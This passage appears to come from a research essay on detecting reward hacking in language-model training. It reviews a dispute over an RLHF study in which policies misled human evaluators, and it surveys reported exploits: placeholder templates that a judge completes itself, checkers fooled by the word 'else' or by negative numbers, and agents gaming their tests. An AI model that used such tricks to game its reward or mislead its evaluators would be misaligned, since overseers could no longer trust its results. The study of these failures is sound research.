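Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on this work. When they reran the question-answering experiment with the general reward model, the training score rose and accuracy slipped, as in the original. But each trained policy gave the same answer, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The model supplied with the original code already chose B 88.5% of the time before reinforcement learning.

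They found that the code cut each story to a few hundred tokens. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that about 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was given no story during training, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

The effect on accuracy is easy to estimate. If a policy can work out the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses between two options on the rest, its accuracy is

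$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = \frac{1+k}{2}.$$

With $k$ at 13%, a perfectly honest and careful reader would score about 57%, perhaps slightly more if the shortened stories contain useful clues. A policy that ignores the story scores 50%. So training could hardly have made the original policy more accurate, whatever the reward encouraged.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both the policy and the reward model the full stories. Llama 2's context window holds only 4,096 tokens, so they switched to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the training score rose with it.

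Chandna and colleagues report that Wen's team defended the limits as intentional, because truncation and limited information are part of realistic human evaluation. The team argued that people short of time can't check a long article either, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. It also stressed that it had never prompted the policy to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper doesn't mention these limits, and that earlier experiments which hid the story from judges gave the judges other help, such as verified quotations.

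Both sides can agree that the judge's flaws pushed the policy towards persuasion. Wen and colleagues ran a gold-reward control, in which correctness improved and the policy misled people far less often when it was wrong. They took this as evidence that flaws in the training reward had caused the misleading answers. The two sides disagree over whether such flaws are typical of RLHF. The reply makes a reasonable case that a judge that can't check everything is typical. It is less convincing about a policy that can't read most of the story, since a company that wanted correct answers would have every reason to fix that.

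The human results still hold after the critique, but in a narrower form. The evaluators could see the passage, and they approved many more wrong answers after training. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and they accept that optimising for human feedback can create incentives to mislead. The flat accuracy loses its value as evidence, because accuracy would have been nearly flat under an honest policy too. Zhou later found the same rising approval and flat accuracy with AI judges and school math problems, where the prompt contained everything needed for the solution.

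The programming result is less settled. The code also shortened roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens. The policy might have written dense programs to fit the limit, which would help explain why evaluators found them hard to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming policy, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### A run that stayed near chance

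The full-story experiment changed the model and the prompts as well as the stories. To separate the effects of these changes, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's stories again and hid them from the reward model.

| | Model | Stories | Accuracy | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | Llama 2 | Shortened | About 52% → 50% | Hacking |
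| Everything changed | Llama 3.1 | Full | 49% → 72% | No hacking |
| Stories shortened again | Llama 3.1 | Shortened | Little better than chance | No hacking |

One group of researchers counts a run as reward hacking if the training score goes up and accuracy goes down. Accuracy didn't go down in their last run, so they write that "already reward hacking disappears".

Accuracy could hardly have fallen, because a policy that ignores which answer is right still gets about half of the two-option questions right, even if it always chooses A. To score far below 50%, it would have to identify the right answer and avoid it, or fail to give a readable answer. Accuracy would therefore have stayed near 50% whether the policy had learned nothing or had learned to write persuasive arguments for answers picked at random. The likelihood ratio between these two explanations is close to 1, so the accuracy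 figure can't distinguish them.

The contrast with the original run is also very small. That run counted as hacking because accuracy fell by about 2 points, or five of the 250 questions in the human study. If training changed whether the policy answered correctly on 40% of those questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy would be about 4 points. A criterion that depends on such a small fall could classify two equally persuasive policies differently by chance.

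The verdict also conflicts with the summary, where Chandna and colleagues attribute the original hacking entirely to the stories being missing for both the policy and the judge. The last run restored both faults, so if they were enough to cause hacking, it should have come back, and by their criterion it did not. Either the older model or the older prompts also mattered, or the criterion missed the hacking. They recognise the first possibility and argue that it would show how fragile the original result is, since a newer model or a modest change of prompt would remove it, but they don't discuss the second.

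Knowing whether the training score rose would help to decide between them. The written account of the last run doesn't report the score, but the figure comparing the runs plots training reward beside accuracy. According to the text, the reward scale differs between reward models, and the plotted reward shows only that the reward increased. Taken literally, that means the training score rose in the last run too. However, the remark comes in a discussion of the reproduced original, so it may not have been meant to cover every run.

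If the score did rise, better reading can hardly have been the main reason, because the judge couldn't see the story. The policy might have become more persuasive, or it might only have learned the required format. Format did matter in the full-story run, where some early answers ran out of space before reaching a conclusion. One accuracy curve for that run starts at 36%, well below chance, and ends at 70%. If the shortened-story run started similarly, learning to finish its answers could have raised accuracy by several points and hidden any drop caused by hacking.

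If the training score rose while accuracy stayed flat, the result would match the expectation Wen and colleagues described. It would also count as a divergence under Yang and colleagues' test, if accuracy replaced their held-out judge. If the training score also stayed flat, training probably failed.

The share of wrong answers that people approved would have been a better test of this run. About half the answers were wrong, so that share had plenty of room to rise. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth would have been less useful, because it starts close to zero when the judge has never seen the story.

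The run does support the criticism of the original setup. It used the same model and prompts as the full-story run, and lacking the full stories lowered its accuracy by about 20 points. This is good evidence that missing information kept accuracy near chance in this setup, and probably in the original one, but it doesn't show that Llama 3.1 had stopped exploiting its reward.

### When accuracy starts at zero

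The floor is even clearer on tasks where guessing rarely works. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes policies trained against process reward models, which score the steps of a solution instead of only its final answer. With one such model, Skywork-1.5B, the training score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy stayed near zero. The paper calls this reward hacking, but it would not count as such under a criterion that required accuracy to fall.

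The paper also tests what the policy had learned by rephrasing its answers and having the judge score them again. The average score had risen from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so style accounted for about 43% of the gain. The rest can't have been much real improvement, because hardly any of the answers were correct. The judge may have been giving credit for wrong reasoning as well as for style.

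*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses almost the same definition of reward hacking as Chandna and colleagues, but applies it to behaviour instead of a run's average scores. Any behaviour that increases the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward counts as a hack. To estimate the hacking rate, the researchers take test examples where a hack is possible and check each answer for the hack specific to that task. This method works for a policy with poor average accuracy, as long as the researchers already know which hack to look for.

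### Definitions that leave weak models out

Some definitions count only successful exploits. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines a hack as an action that the developers or users did not intend and that scores highly on the evaluation function. Under this definition, an agent that tampers with a test and still fails has not hacked, even if the attempt is obvious.

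*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) suggests how much gaming researchers can miss if they check only passing work. The paper gives verdicts on five models' attempts at 97 tasks each, and counts 136 of the 485 attempts as gamed. Of those 136, 23 passed, 50 earned partial credit and 63 failed, so checking only the passing attempts would have missed five-sixths of the gaming.

In four of the five models, gaming was more common in failed attempts than in passing ones. GPT-Sol, for example, gamed in 58% of failed attempts and 48% of passing ones. Sonnet showed the opposite pattern, with 11% of failed attempts and 20% of passing ones, so a failed task isn't a reliable sign of gaming either. Gemini's rate in failed attempts was 26%, or 52% after excluding the half that contained nothing that could be assessed. *OWE-Bench*, where exploit attempts were much rarer, also found no simple link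 with weakness. The model that attempted exploits most often, in 5.3% of its trials, ranked in the middle.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) go further in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* and make a strong training score part of the definition of a hacking model. They wanted to detect exploits that a policy doesn't mention in its reasoning. They reasoned that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem. Their method cuts the written reasoning short at several points, forces the policy to answer, and measures how early it can earn the reward. A policy that has copied a leaked answer can often earn it almost immediately.

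To test the method, they needed models that were clearly hacking. For each task, they first trained a model without a loophole, then another with one, such as a checker that accepted any negative number as the answer to a math problem. They trained the second model until its reward exceeded the first's, and only then called it a hacking model.

Under this definition, a policy with a low training score cannot be a hacking model, so that is not an experimental finding. Suppose the model trained without a loophole earns the reward on 60% of problems. A policy that solves 15% honestly and exploits the loophole on another 40% earns the reward on 55%, so it doesn't count as a hacking model, although nearly three-quarters of its reward comes from the loophole. A policy that solves 60% honestly and exploits the loophole on another 2% does count.

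The definition suits its purpose, since developing a detector requires clear examples. It also allows for policies with a low held-out score, because it compares the rewards from each model's own training. A policy could beat the honest model in training by exploiting its loophole everywhere, then score zero once the loophole is removed.

To judge a single answer, Wang, Joshi and colleagues check whether it still succeeds without a working loophole. Wang, Pham and colleagues use the same kind of test, which can find hacks in a policy of any strength.

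When no honest model is available for comparison, their detector also relies on an assumption about a weak model. It uses the policy from before reinforcement learning as the standard and assumes that this policy doesn't hack. If the initial policy already copied leaked answers occasionally, the standard would be too lenient, and the detector would miss some hacks and make the trained policy look more honest than it was.

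The researchers left the study's smallest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, out of the comparison for one coding task even though it had hacked the task. The checker accepted any program that contained the word "else", and the model's exploit skipped the reasoning altogether, so the detector had nothing to measure. Someone who saw only the gap in the results might suppose that the model had been too weak to hack.

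### The argument in its bare form

Neither side in the dispute over RLHF argues that a policy would have scored higher if it had hacked its judge. Chandna and colleagues instead reason that because accuracy didn't fall, there was no hacking. Su comes closer to the first argument in *When the Judge Gets Played* but doesn't state it. One run jumped from about 5% to 95% on new questions, and Su remarks that every other model and reward mix "looked completely normal".

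If that remark means that the other runs had not learned the same trick, the inference is fairly good. GPT-4o supplied the reward in the run that jumped and also graded the new questions, so a formatting trick that worked in training would probably have worked on those questions too. That run was also an accidental positive control, because it showed that the evaluation could reveal such an exploit. If four in five exploits would have caused a jump by the end of training, and honest runs never jump, a curve without a jump lowers the probability of hacking from 50% to 17%.

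The inference is weaker for exploits that don't carry over to new questions, such as memorised wrong answers that the judge happens to accept. Checking for those would require the training scores and some of the training answers. The inference is also weaker for reward mixes that gave GPT-4o's rating less weight, since formatting could then raise the reward by less, and it doesn't apply to training past the last checkpoint.

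*Debate as Reward* (2026) shows that such a conclusion can quickly go out of date. The study trained a policy to propose research ideas, and a judge compared each proposal with the abstract of a real paper. The average training score stayed near zero for the first six epochs (passes through the training data), then rose sharply and was close to the maximum of 1 by epoch 11.

The policy had learned to submit a template with a placeholder where the idea should have been. The judge, which was given the real abstract, filled in the missing idea and gave the policy full marks for matching it. The researchers found this by reading answers that had earned the full reward, then changed the judge.

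A judge that had not seen the abstract would not have known what idea the placeholders stood for, so it would probably have rejected them. The held-out score could therefore have been low both at epoch 5, when the policy had probably not learned to hack, and at epoch 11, when it had.

EleutherAI worded its own negative result more carefully, describing the runs in which its models barely hacked as a "failure to elicit hacking". This leaves open whether the models, the prompts or the training were responsible. EleutherAI also proposed testing "canaries", easily hackable problems placed in an evaluation set to reveal when hacking begins.
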